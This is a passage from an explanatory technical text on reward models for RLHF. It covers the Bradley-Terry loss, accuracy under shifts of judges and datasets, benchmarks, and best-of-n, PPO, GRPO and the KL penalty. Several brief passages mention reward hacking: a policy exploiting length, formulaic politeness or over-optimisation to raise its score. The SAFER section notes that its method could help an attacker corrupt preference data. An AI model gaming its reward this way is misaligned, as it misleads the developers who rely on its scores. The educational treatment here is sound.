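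In practice, scores are more consistent across prompts than the mathematics guarantees. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models respond 32 times to each of 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. They averaged each model's scores on each prompt, then tried to predict these averages with a simple linear model that received only the prompt. This might well have been impossible if the offsets were arbitrary. For one reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. Part of that comes from distinguishing mathematics prompts from chat prompts, but the predictions also worked within categories, explaining 19% to 34% of the variation in mathematics.

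Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with few responses each, so a network may generalise more easily by using one scale for all of them. Or some responses, such as refusals, may lose on almost any prompt, which would give different prompts something in common. Neither explanation would make the scale trustworthy, because a model could consistently score code above poetry even if the code was no better.

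The researchers' own application avoids this problem. They used the predictions to choose which language model should handle each prompt. This compares models on the same prompt, so any offset cancels out.

### Training on pairs, scoring one at a time

The loss depends on two responses, but the network scores them one at a time. During training, the program runs the prompt with each response through the same network, then takes the difference between the two scores. After training, the network can score a single response without the subtraction.

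Suppose the policy now writes a third frog story. The program joins it to the prompt, runs the text through the network, takes the vector at the last token and computes the weighted sum. If the result is 0.9, the new story ranks below the story with 1.2 and above the one with 0.2, though no judge has read it. The formula also predicts that the new story would beat the first 42.6% of the time and the second 66.8% of the time. To choose the best of a hundred stories, the program scores each one and keeps the highest.

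The same design reduced the computation needed to train on InstructGPT's rankings. When a contractor ranked nine responses, the reward model had to read each one only once to compute the differences in score for all 36 pairs. Keeping these comparisons in one batch also prevented overfitting. As separate examples, they would have used each response in eight updates, giving the model repeated chances to memorise it. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-back comparisons with the single batch. They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, because otherwise a prompt with nine responses would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four.

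They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, because it saved computation and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. Like the contractors, the reward model only has to recognise a good response, so it can be much smaller than the policy.

OpenAI also used the scores outside training. To give GPT-3 a fair chance in the evaluations, two researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make it follow instructions when placed before the prompt. The winning text was the one that gave GPT-3's responses the highest reward score over a set of prompts. Both researchers' texts were scored on the same set, so the offsets did not affect the result.

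### What the formula assumes about judges

The calculation is simple because it relies on strong assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a fixed value for a given prompt. A judge sees that value plus her own bias for that response, and she picks the response with the higher total. For every pair, the difference between her two biases is a random draw from the same logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve.

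The precise shape of the curve makes little difference. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, and after rescaling, its predicted probabilities stay within about one percentage point of the Bradley-Terry ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to its better fit with data and easier mathematics.

The assumption that comparisons are independent is less realistic. A contractor who likes formal prose applies that taste to every story she ranks, but the loss treats each of her comparisons as separate evidence. Her comparisons may reveal much more about her own preferences than about those of other judges.

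The single scale rules out loops, and it also fixes how strong each preference must be relative to the others. If judges prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, the formula requires them to prefer A to C by nine to one. If they prefer A to C by only four to one, their order is still consistent, but no set of scores fits their preferences exactly.

Unanimous judgments are also a problem, because no finite gap between two scores gives a probability of exactly 100%, so the gap would have to be infinite. Sun and colleagues mention earlier critics who raised this problem of hard boundaries, as well as the problem of loops.

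People also use the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots in public contests. In one count, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 each, which is plenty for estimating 130 strengths. In a typical preference dataset, however, each response appears in just one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as scores, too few to estimate each score separately.

A reward model avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate the scores separately. The network calculates each score from the text, so a comparison between two frog stories also affects the scores of other stories with similar qualities. The idea goes back at least to 1973, when Springall published a version of the Bradley-Terry model that calculates each score from known features of the item. Such a model can make predictions for an item that nobody has yet compared. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's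 predicted preferences approach the true probabilities as comparisons accumulate, under conditions that include successful training and a smooth relationship between the score and a fixed numerical description of the text. The proof gives the method theoretical support, but doesn't show that a given dataset is large enough.

Their main reply to the critics is that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. If the true values of three responses are 1, 2 and 3, scores of 1, 10 and 11 work just as well for picking the best. On this view, even the Bradley-Terry formula is optional. A developer could label each response a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response, and use its output as the score. Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six base models and concluded that the classifiers are a workable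 alternative.

Only the order of the scores matters when a program keeps the best of several responses. The size of the differences also matters in reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model, because training balances each gain in score against the penalty. If three responses score 1, 10 and 11, going from the first to the second justifies a much larger departure from the starting model than going from the second to the third.

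Few people defend the formula as literally true. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general probabilistic model, showing that it depends on particular assumptions about how quality is distributed. The practical reasons to use it are that it is easy to train and that it worked in early RLHF projects.

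### Adding margins, attributes and pairs

When judges record how much better the winner is, developers can add a margin to the loss so that the model separates clear winners by more. Meta did this for Llama 2, subtracting the margin from the score gap inside the loss. Lambert gives the example of a response rated 5 that beats one rated 2, which makes the margin 3. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, it has ranked them correctly, but the margin raises the loss from 0.313 to 2.127. Training then pushes the scores apart strongly until the gap is well above 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

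Another variant, the Plackett-Luce model, predicts a judge's whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response and then of the best among the remainder. For three frog stories with scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2, it gives the first story a 47.4% chance of ranking top and the second a 66.8% chance of beating the third, so the probability of that order is 31.7%. With only two responses, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

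A multi-attribute reward model predicts several ratings for each response, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them with weights. Suppose a response gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, and the weights are 1 and −0.5. Its total is 2.5. A developer who wants shorter responses can change the second weight to −1, which cuts the total to 1, without retraining anything. The weights also make the developer's priorities visible. However, people have to rate every attribute, which is expensive. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, that nobody can see why a response got its helpfulness rating. The weighted total is still a single number, so it fits circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no better than an ordinary score does.

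Models that read both responses together can fit a loop of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because they can give each pair any probability. But to compare every pair among 64 candidates, such a model must run 2,016 times, while an ordinary reward model runs 64 times. Its result may also depend on which response comes first. And reinforcement learning needs a reward for a single response, so the developer has to decide what to compare each new response with.

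A compromise is to give each response more than one number and derive the preference from those. For example, three responses could be spaced evenly around a circle, with the sine of the angle between two of them replacing the score gap. After suitable scaling, A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each with odds of two to one, and the network still reads each response only once. The drawback is that a loop like this has no best response. A developer who wants a written explanation can instead ask a language model to compare the responses in words.

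### What drives the score inside the network

The formula doesn't specify which properties of a response should raise its score, so the model can learn to use any pattern that helps predict the judges' choices, even one the judges wouldn't endorse, such as sheer length. Researchers have recently begun to look inside reward models to find out which patterns they use.

Standard tools for studying language models rely on the output layer, which reward models no longer have. *reward-lens* (2026) presents an open-source library that adapts these tools to use the reward head's weights instead. The final vector is roughly a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, so a researcher can calculate how much each part raised or lowered a response's score. The library's developers tested it on two public reward models, with about 695 pairs of responses for each.

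Huo and colleagues asked what the final vector contains. They froze a range of public reward models and trained a small classifier on each one's vectors to detect whether a response was harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or verbose. No reward model ranked near the top for all six. When the classifier only had to separate harmful responses from harmless ones, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%.

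These figures have two limitations. First, five reward models have an accuracy of exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that the classifiers were giving the more common label every time. Second, a successful classifier shows that the vector contains the information, but the reward head may give that information almost no weight.

Huo and colleagues also tried using the vectors to spot unreliable scores. They grouped vectors from responses with known attributes and measured how far each new response's vector was from every group. During reinforcement learning, they discarded responses whose vectors were far from all the groups. The resulting policy beat the starting model 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% when they kept every response and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. This suggests that scores are less reliable for responses with unfamiliar vectors, though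 each method was run only once.

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose score is easier to interpret. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They kept the first half of Llama 3 8B's layers and passed the last token's vector through the autoencoder, which has about 65,000 features, at most 192 of which can be active at once. The model multiplies each active feature's strength by its weight and adds the results to get the score. It learned the weights from comparisons. GPT-4o described each feature after reading passages that activate it.

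| GPT-4o's description | Weight (× 10,000) | A passage that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A chemistry answer of 247 in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke about nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | A service that steals credit card details |

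The signs of the weights are reassuring, but the passages fit the descriptions only loosely. "Feel free to ask" is a stock ending for a chatbot's response and has little to do with ethics. If that feature raises the score, a policy could earn some reward through formulaic politeness. Similarly, a boxed answer looks like careful mathematics whether or not it is right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a feature affects the score. They picked the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the safe responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the feature's weight directly.

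Making their model easier to read did not make it less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, it scored 73.6, while a conventional model from the company Skywork with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8. But two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other open model in the comparison. The features also belong to a reward model designed to have them, so an ordinary reward model may rely on different patterns.

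Researchers can also apply a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers looked for the features whose activity differed most between the preferred and rejected responses in safety data. GPT-4o then rated how relevant each feature was to safety, and the researchers kept the top-rated ones. They used these features to choose which comparisons in the training data to corrupt or clean up, so the method could help an attacker as well as a developer.

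A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from, not only on the comparisons it was trained on. The 2026 study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* treated every token in the vocabulary as a complete response and looked at which words scored highest and lowest. Using word lists from psychology, it found that reward models built on Llama favoured different values from those built on Google's Gemma. The same differences appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to words, both before and after instruction fine-tuning.

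The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the differences persisted. Because the test used one-word responses, it can't measure how much these leanings matter in a full response. But the results do mean that two developers could use the same comparisons and training method and end up with reward models that favour different values, because they started from different base models.

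## How accurate reward models are on unfamiliar responses and people

A reward model can score any text, even text very different from its training data. To test whether the scores still match people's choices, researchers keep some comparisons out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of these held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the judge preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

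### How to read an accuracy figure

InstructGPT's labellers sometimes disagreed about which response was better, which limited the accuracy a reward model could reach to somewhere between 72.6% and about 84%. The exact limit depends on how the disagreements were spread across pairs of responses, and so does the quality of the reward models' 72.4% score. If every pair split the labellers 84 to 16, the limit was about 84%, and a model with 72.4% accuracy matched the majority's choice on about 83% of pairs. If the labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the limit was 72.6%, and the same model was right about nearly every unanimous pair, with almost no room to improve.

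Some tests avoid such disagreements by using pairs in which one response is objectively wrong. The highest achievable accuracy on these tests is close to 100%, but they measure only whether a reward model recognises correct answers, and people's preferences also depend on other qualities.

A reward model's accuracy figure also applies only to the judges, prompts and responses in the test. All three can change once a developer starts using the reward model. The product's users are different people from the contractors and ask about subjects the contractors never saw, and the policy may write responses unlike the ones in the comparisons.

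### New judges

Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on labellers whose comparisons were not in the training data. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on comparisons from four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers included in training and 69.6 ± 0.9% for those left out.

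This is a small drop. The models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing, and they predicted a new labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller would have. So they had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared. But the labellers who were left out had been hired through the same process, worked from the same guidelines and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. The result is much weaker evidence about people with different backgrounds or instructions, such as the participants from 75 countries whom Kirk and colleagues recruited.

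### A change of dataset

OpenAI's test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data but still used the same product. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a bigger change by training reward models on one public preference dataset and testing them on others with the same broad aim.

Three of their datasets concern helpfulness. Anthropic Helpful contains people's choices between short chat responses, and the preferred ones average 56 tokens. In HelpSteer3, several annotators graded each preference, and the preferred responses average 389 tokens. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, and the preferred responses average 275 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's own labels.

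| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Comparing down a column is fairest, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. The accuracy of the model trained on HelpSteer3 falls by 18 points when it is tested on Anthropic Helpful instead. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there, so about 7 of the 18 points reflect a harder test and about 12 reflect poor transfer.

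That 61.0% is only slightly better than the score from always picking the longer response, which is the preferred one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs. The same rule would do badly on the study's three harmlessness datasets, where the longer response is preferred in only 34% to 43% of pairs. A reward model that learned to favour length from helpfulness data would therefore be relying on a pattern that reverses in harmlessness data.

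These datasets differ in their prompts, responses, judges and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference reduced accuracy.

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when the judge is less capable than the model being trained. They used a small reward model in place of the judge. They trained it on half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong training and hope that the larger model will do better than the small one. The team wanted to know whether any improvement would hold on a different dataset.

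Despite the paper's title, the larger model trained with the simplest method beat its small teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, typically by about two points. But it was 6.4 points less accurate on average than a large model trained on the new dataset's own labels. Large models trained on the original labels of a different dataset fell short by 5.2 points. So at least in these experiments, most of the gap came from changing the dataset, and only about 1.2 points came from using weak labels.

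Le and colleagues also tried penalising the larger model for moving its internal vectors away from those of the pretrained network. This reduced the drop in accuracy from weak labels to 0.2 points, but didn't reduce the drop from changing datasets. Some results were still poor. For example, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its own teacher's 59.4%, and adjusting the penalty didn't fix this.

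### Responses from another model

Reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to responses from the policy, whereas many public datasets contain responses from other models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true quality of each response, so ArmoRM itself had the maximum accuracy of 100%.

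Several reward models were trained from the same small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using pairs of responses written by the policy, pairs from UltraFeedback, or a mixture of the two. The model trained only on UltraFeedback judged 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The model trained only on the policy's pairs was correct on 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's. Training on an even mixture gave 75.8% and 64.0%, so it lost little accuracy on either kind of pair.

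None of the trained models did very well on the policy's own responses, probably because two responses from the same language model are often similar in quality. The reward model has to tell such responses apart during reinforcement learning. A developer may therefore measure 76% accuracy on a public dataset, then train a policy with a reward model whose accuracy on that policy's responses is closer to 59%.

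### Requests for a particular style

People also want different things from the same request. In the example of the chatbot that stopped mentioning student grants, the reward model had no information about which users were poor. *RMGAP*, a benchmark from 2026, includes what the user wants in the prompt, so a lack of this information can't explain a reward model's mistakes.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) had language models write four responses to each of a set of ordinary prompts, differing in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward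 model passes if it scores the response that the prompt was written for highest.

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models and language-model judges. The best one chose the most suitable of the four responses 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The same models score higher when they compare only two responses at a time. The highest accuracy on pairs was 69.97%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is lower on sets of four largely because a model has to score the right response above all three others. If each of those comparisons came out right 70% of the time independently, all three would do so only 34% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the comparisons aren't independent. The low score on sets of four is therefore not evidence of a separate weakness.

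Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The best ordinary reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, chose the right response 49.16% of the time and ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings 58% of the time. Qwen3, a language model with 235 billion parameters, chose the right response 49.27% of the time when asked to rank all four at once, but it gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time.

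The benchmark's weakness is that no user stated any of these preferences. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and other language models did most of the checking. Zhou and Li inspected a 20% sample by hand. Some prompts may suit two of the responses about equally well, which would put the real ceiling below 100%. Scores were lowest for mathematics and code, but all those answers had passed a correctness check, so the low scores reflect difficulty in matching styles and do not measure the ability to recognise wrong answers.

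### RewardBench and its successor

Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, in 2024. According to Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, it had 2,985 prompts with two responses each, covering easy chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A typical coding item paired a correct program with one that had a bug. Reward models soon did well on it, and one with only 3 billion parameters scored 90.9%.

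*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder replacement that Lambert also worked on, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unpublished requests that people had typed to chatbots. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from tests of language models, so it was hard to tell whether a reward model that did well on both had learned something general or had only seen similar questions. Most prompts in the new benchmark have four responses, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25% on those. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

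The table compares Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall score in the paper, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

| Domain | What the scorer has to do | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Spot invented or mistaken claims | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Check rules such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
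| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Prefer the right decision to help or refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Prefer a response that stays on the question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Treat equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Overall | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties domain has a different scoring rule. A language model asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly answer "red" or "green". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might teach the policy to always say "red".

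The best ordinary reward model on *RMGAP*, a Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, scored 49.16%. On RewardBench 2 it scored 78.4 overall but only 50.0 on precise instructions. Both *RMGAP* and the precise instructions test depend on a specific demand in the prompt, and most of the wrong responses would be good without it. This suggests that current reward models are better at recognising generally good text than at checking whether it is what the user asked for.

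Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to see what affects the score. One dataset of comparisons helped most with safety and focus, another helped most with factuality, and combining them worked better than using either alone. For mathematics, the choice of language model mattered more. Reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat ones built on Llama models with 70 billion. Eight of their eighteen best models were trained for two passes through the comparisons, which is evidence against the usual advice to train for only one.

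### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers hope that a more accurate reward model will improve the language model, and it does for the simplest use of the scores, which is picking the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from a set of tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions, then had each of 113 reward models select the one it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In a smaller study, Le and colleagues also found that their more accurate reward models were better at choosing the best of four responses.

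In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a large difference in reward models' benchmark scores could have almost no effect on the policy. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B, with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. It averaged around 60 afterward with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, as long as the reward model was closely related to the policy and had trained on similar prompts.

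The reward model's origin mattered much more. Several reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had top benchmark scores but often failed to improve the policy at all. Yet Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B started from the same base model and differ only in their post-training. Policies also did worse when the reward model's training prompts were unlike those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on other benchmarks, where scores predicted how well reward models picked responses but were poor predictors of results with PPO.

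Frick and colleagues had already reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. By contrast, Huo and colleagues report a strong correlation between a policy's results after PPO and how well their classifiers could detect qualities such as correctness and harmlessness in the reward model's vectors. Their benchmark doesn't rank pairs of responses, so both findings could be right.

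### Why the spread of scores matters

Razin and colleagues propose a reason why a reward model's accuracy can fail to predict the result of training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate reward model can still give all the policy's responses nearly the same score, which provides little signal for improving the policy through reinforcement learning.

Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt equally often, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Reward model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. A basic reinforcement learning update raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how far its score is from the average. The best response is 0.01 above average under A and 0.4 under B. B also wrongly lowers the probability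 of the middle response, but if the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, the average true quality of its responses starts to rise 20 times as fast under B as under A.

In this example, the developer could simply multiply A's scores by 40. Rescaling helps less when a reward model's scores vary widely across responses in general but very little across the ones this policy tends to write. For instance, the model might score gibberish and sensible prose very differently, but give almost the same score to different sensible answers.

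Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance at the start of training. Cutting V to a thousandth of its value, with everything else equal, makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is.

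From this, the researchers also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly can improve it quickly if it gives a much higher score to one good response that the policy already writes fairly often. And because the variance depends on which responses the policy writes, the better of two reward models can differ from one policy to another. Both proofs assume that each response has its own adjustable probability, which is much simpler than a real language model, so the researchers ran experiments as well.

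They used the reward models trained from Pythia-2.8B, adjusted to put their scores on the same overall scale. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
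| Trained on an even mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model could work better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined true quality. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses.

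The negative figure comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately made perfectly accurate but slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued, because policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

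In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one (65.4 on RewardBench) had the highest variance for every policy tested. Its scores rose the most during training, but the true quality of the responses didn't rise to match. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best choice either, because the best one depended on the policy.

All of these experiments used small policies and another reward model in place of people, so it is less certain how much variance matters for a large chatbot trained on human comparisons. Malik and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the policy, but they attributed this to the shared origins of the two models and did not test variance as the cause. For reinforcement learning, they advise developers to copy the training recipe of the top reward model on a benchmark and apply it to a model from the same family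 as the policy, rather than download the top reward model itself.

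## How the scores are used to train the language model

A reward model only produces scores, which affect what users see only when a developer uses them. The simplest way to use them leaves the language model unchanged.

### Choosing the best of several samples

In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the response with the highest score. The developer can replace the reward model at any time without retraining the language model. The drawback is that each response the user sees requires generating n responses and running the reward model n times.

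Larger values of n soon bring little extra benefit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the chosen response outscores a single new sample from the same model at most n/(n+1) of the time. The new sample and the n candidates are all equally likely to have the highest score, so the new sample scores highest once in n+1 times. The chosen response therefore wins 80% of the time for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100, though ties would lower these figures. These are wins by reward model score, and people would presumably prefer the chosen response less often.

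### Fine-tuning on the best samples

Rejection sampling moves the extra computation from use to training. The language model writes many responses to each of a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the best ones as if they were demonstrations. Lambert recommends 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling to make them differ. The name comes from a statistical method that draws samples from a simple distribution and discards some so that the rest follow a more complicated one.

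The developer has to decide how to select the best responses. In an example from Lambert's course, a model writes four responses to each of five prompts. Keeping the top response to each prompt gives responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Lambert warns that the second method can favour easy prompts. It also relies on comparing scores across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't train scores to be comparable in that way.

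Rejection sampling uses the scores only to choose which responses to train on. It discards responses that narrowly missed the cut along with terrible ones, so the model never trains on what was wrong with either. The samples also come from the model before fine-tuning, so they become outdated as it changes. Still, the method needs no reinforcement learning, and Meta used it for Llama 2. Lambert calls instruction fine-tuning followed by rejection sampling a strong baseline. He says nobody has published a fully open reproduction, and he suspects that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

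### One reinforcement learning update

Reinforcement learning uses bad responses as well as good ones. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the calculation is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that the language model writes the responses itself and each one is weighted by its reward. In practice, developers first subtract a baseline from the reward, which makes some of the weights negative.

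Suppose that a policy can give only three responses to some prompt. It gives the first with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. (A real policy can write more responses than anyone could list.) One update goes like this:

1. The program takes a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a response to each by sampling.
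2. The reward model scores every finished response.
3. The program subtracts the baseline, which is an estimate of what the policy usually scores on that prompt. Here the average score is 0.7, so the three responses are left with −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. This difference is called the advantage.
4. For each sampled response, the program calculates which small changes to the parameters would make its tokens more probable. It multiplies these changes by the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses them, and averages over the batch.
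5. The program applies the averaged change and starts again with new samples from the updated policy.

The baseline reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction. If the reward model scored these responses 5, 6 and 7, then without a baseline, training would strongly increase the probability of every sampled response, including the worst one. The better responses would get larger increases and eventually become the most likely, but only after many samples.

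The baseline rises as the policy improves. At first, the second response scores above average, so its probability increases. Once the policy's average score passes 1, the same response is below average and its probability starts to fall.

The reward model gives one score to the whole response, so this simple update treats every token in it alike. If a frog story scores well because of its ending, the update makes its dull opening more probable too. Other stories with dull openings will score badly, and over many samples these effects partly cancel out.

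### What PPO and GRPO add

Sampling long responses is slow, so developers prefer to take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, and a large change based on it could make the policy worse. PPO limits such changes by clipping, which compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Once the ratio of the two leaves a narrow range, moving the probability further in the same direction no longer improves that token's term in the training objective. Suppose the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it sampled a response with a positive advantage. Once the probability reaches 0.12, raising it further does not increase the token's term for this batch.

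PPO also normally learns its baseline, using a separate network called the value function. At each token, this network takes the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. If the prediction rises sharply when the frog outwits the heron, the tokens in that passage receive more of the credit. Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's value function as a copy of the reward model, which was already trained to score text. The drawback is that the developer has to train another large network alongside the policy.

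Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping but drops the value function, which saves memory. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so their advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The standard version then divides these by the group's standard deviation, about 0.71, to give 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO needs several samples for each prompt, and every token in a response gets the same advantage, even if some passages are better than others.

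Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, any constant the reward model adds to all of that prompt's scores cancels out. Razin and colleagues found that a policy can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model if its responses all get nearly the same score. GRPO enlarges such small differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. This helps if the small differences are real, but it amplifies noise if they are not.

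### The penalty for leaving the reference model

With either algorithm, the usual objective is to maximise

expected score − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is normally a fixed copy of the model that reinforcement learning started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL = average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses y that the policy writes

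Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's. If the two models always assign the same probabilities, the KL divergence is 0. If the policy's responses are typically 10 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the divergence is about 2.3. The number β sets how many points are subtracted from the score per unit of divergence.

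The penalty is used mainly because the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those in the comparisons it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving. Beirami and colleagues point out that a small divergence also suggests that the policy has kept most of the reference model's abilities. Without a penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring response every time, even if its score was only slightly higher than the next.

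When training InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the penalty at each token. It also found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at some public language tests, so it mixed in updates that raise the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. This greatly reduced the drop in test performance and made little difference to the labellers' preferences. Strictly speaking, the name InstructGPT refers to the models trained with these added updates.

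### The policy that best balances score and penalty

The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues give as background to their own results:

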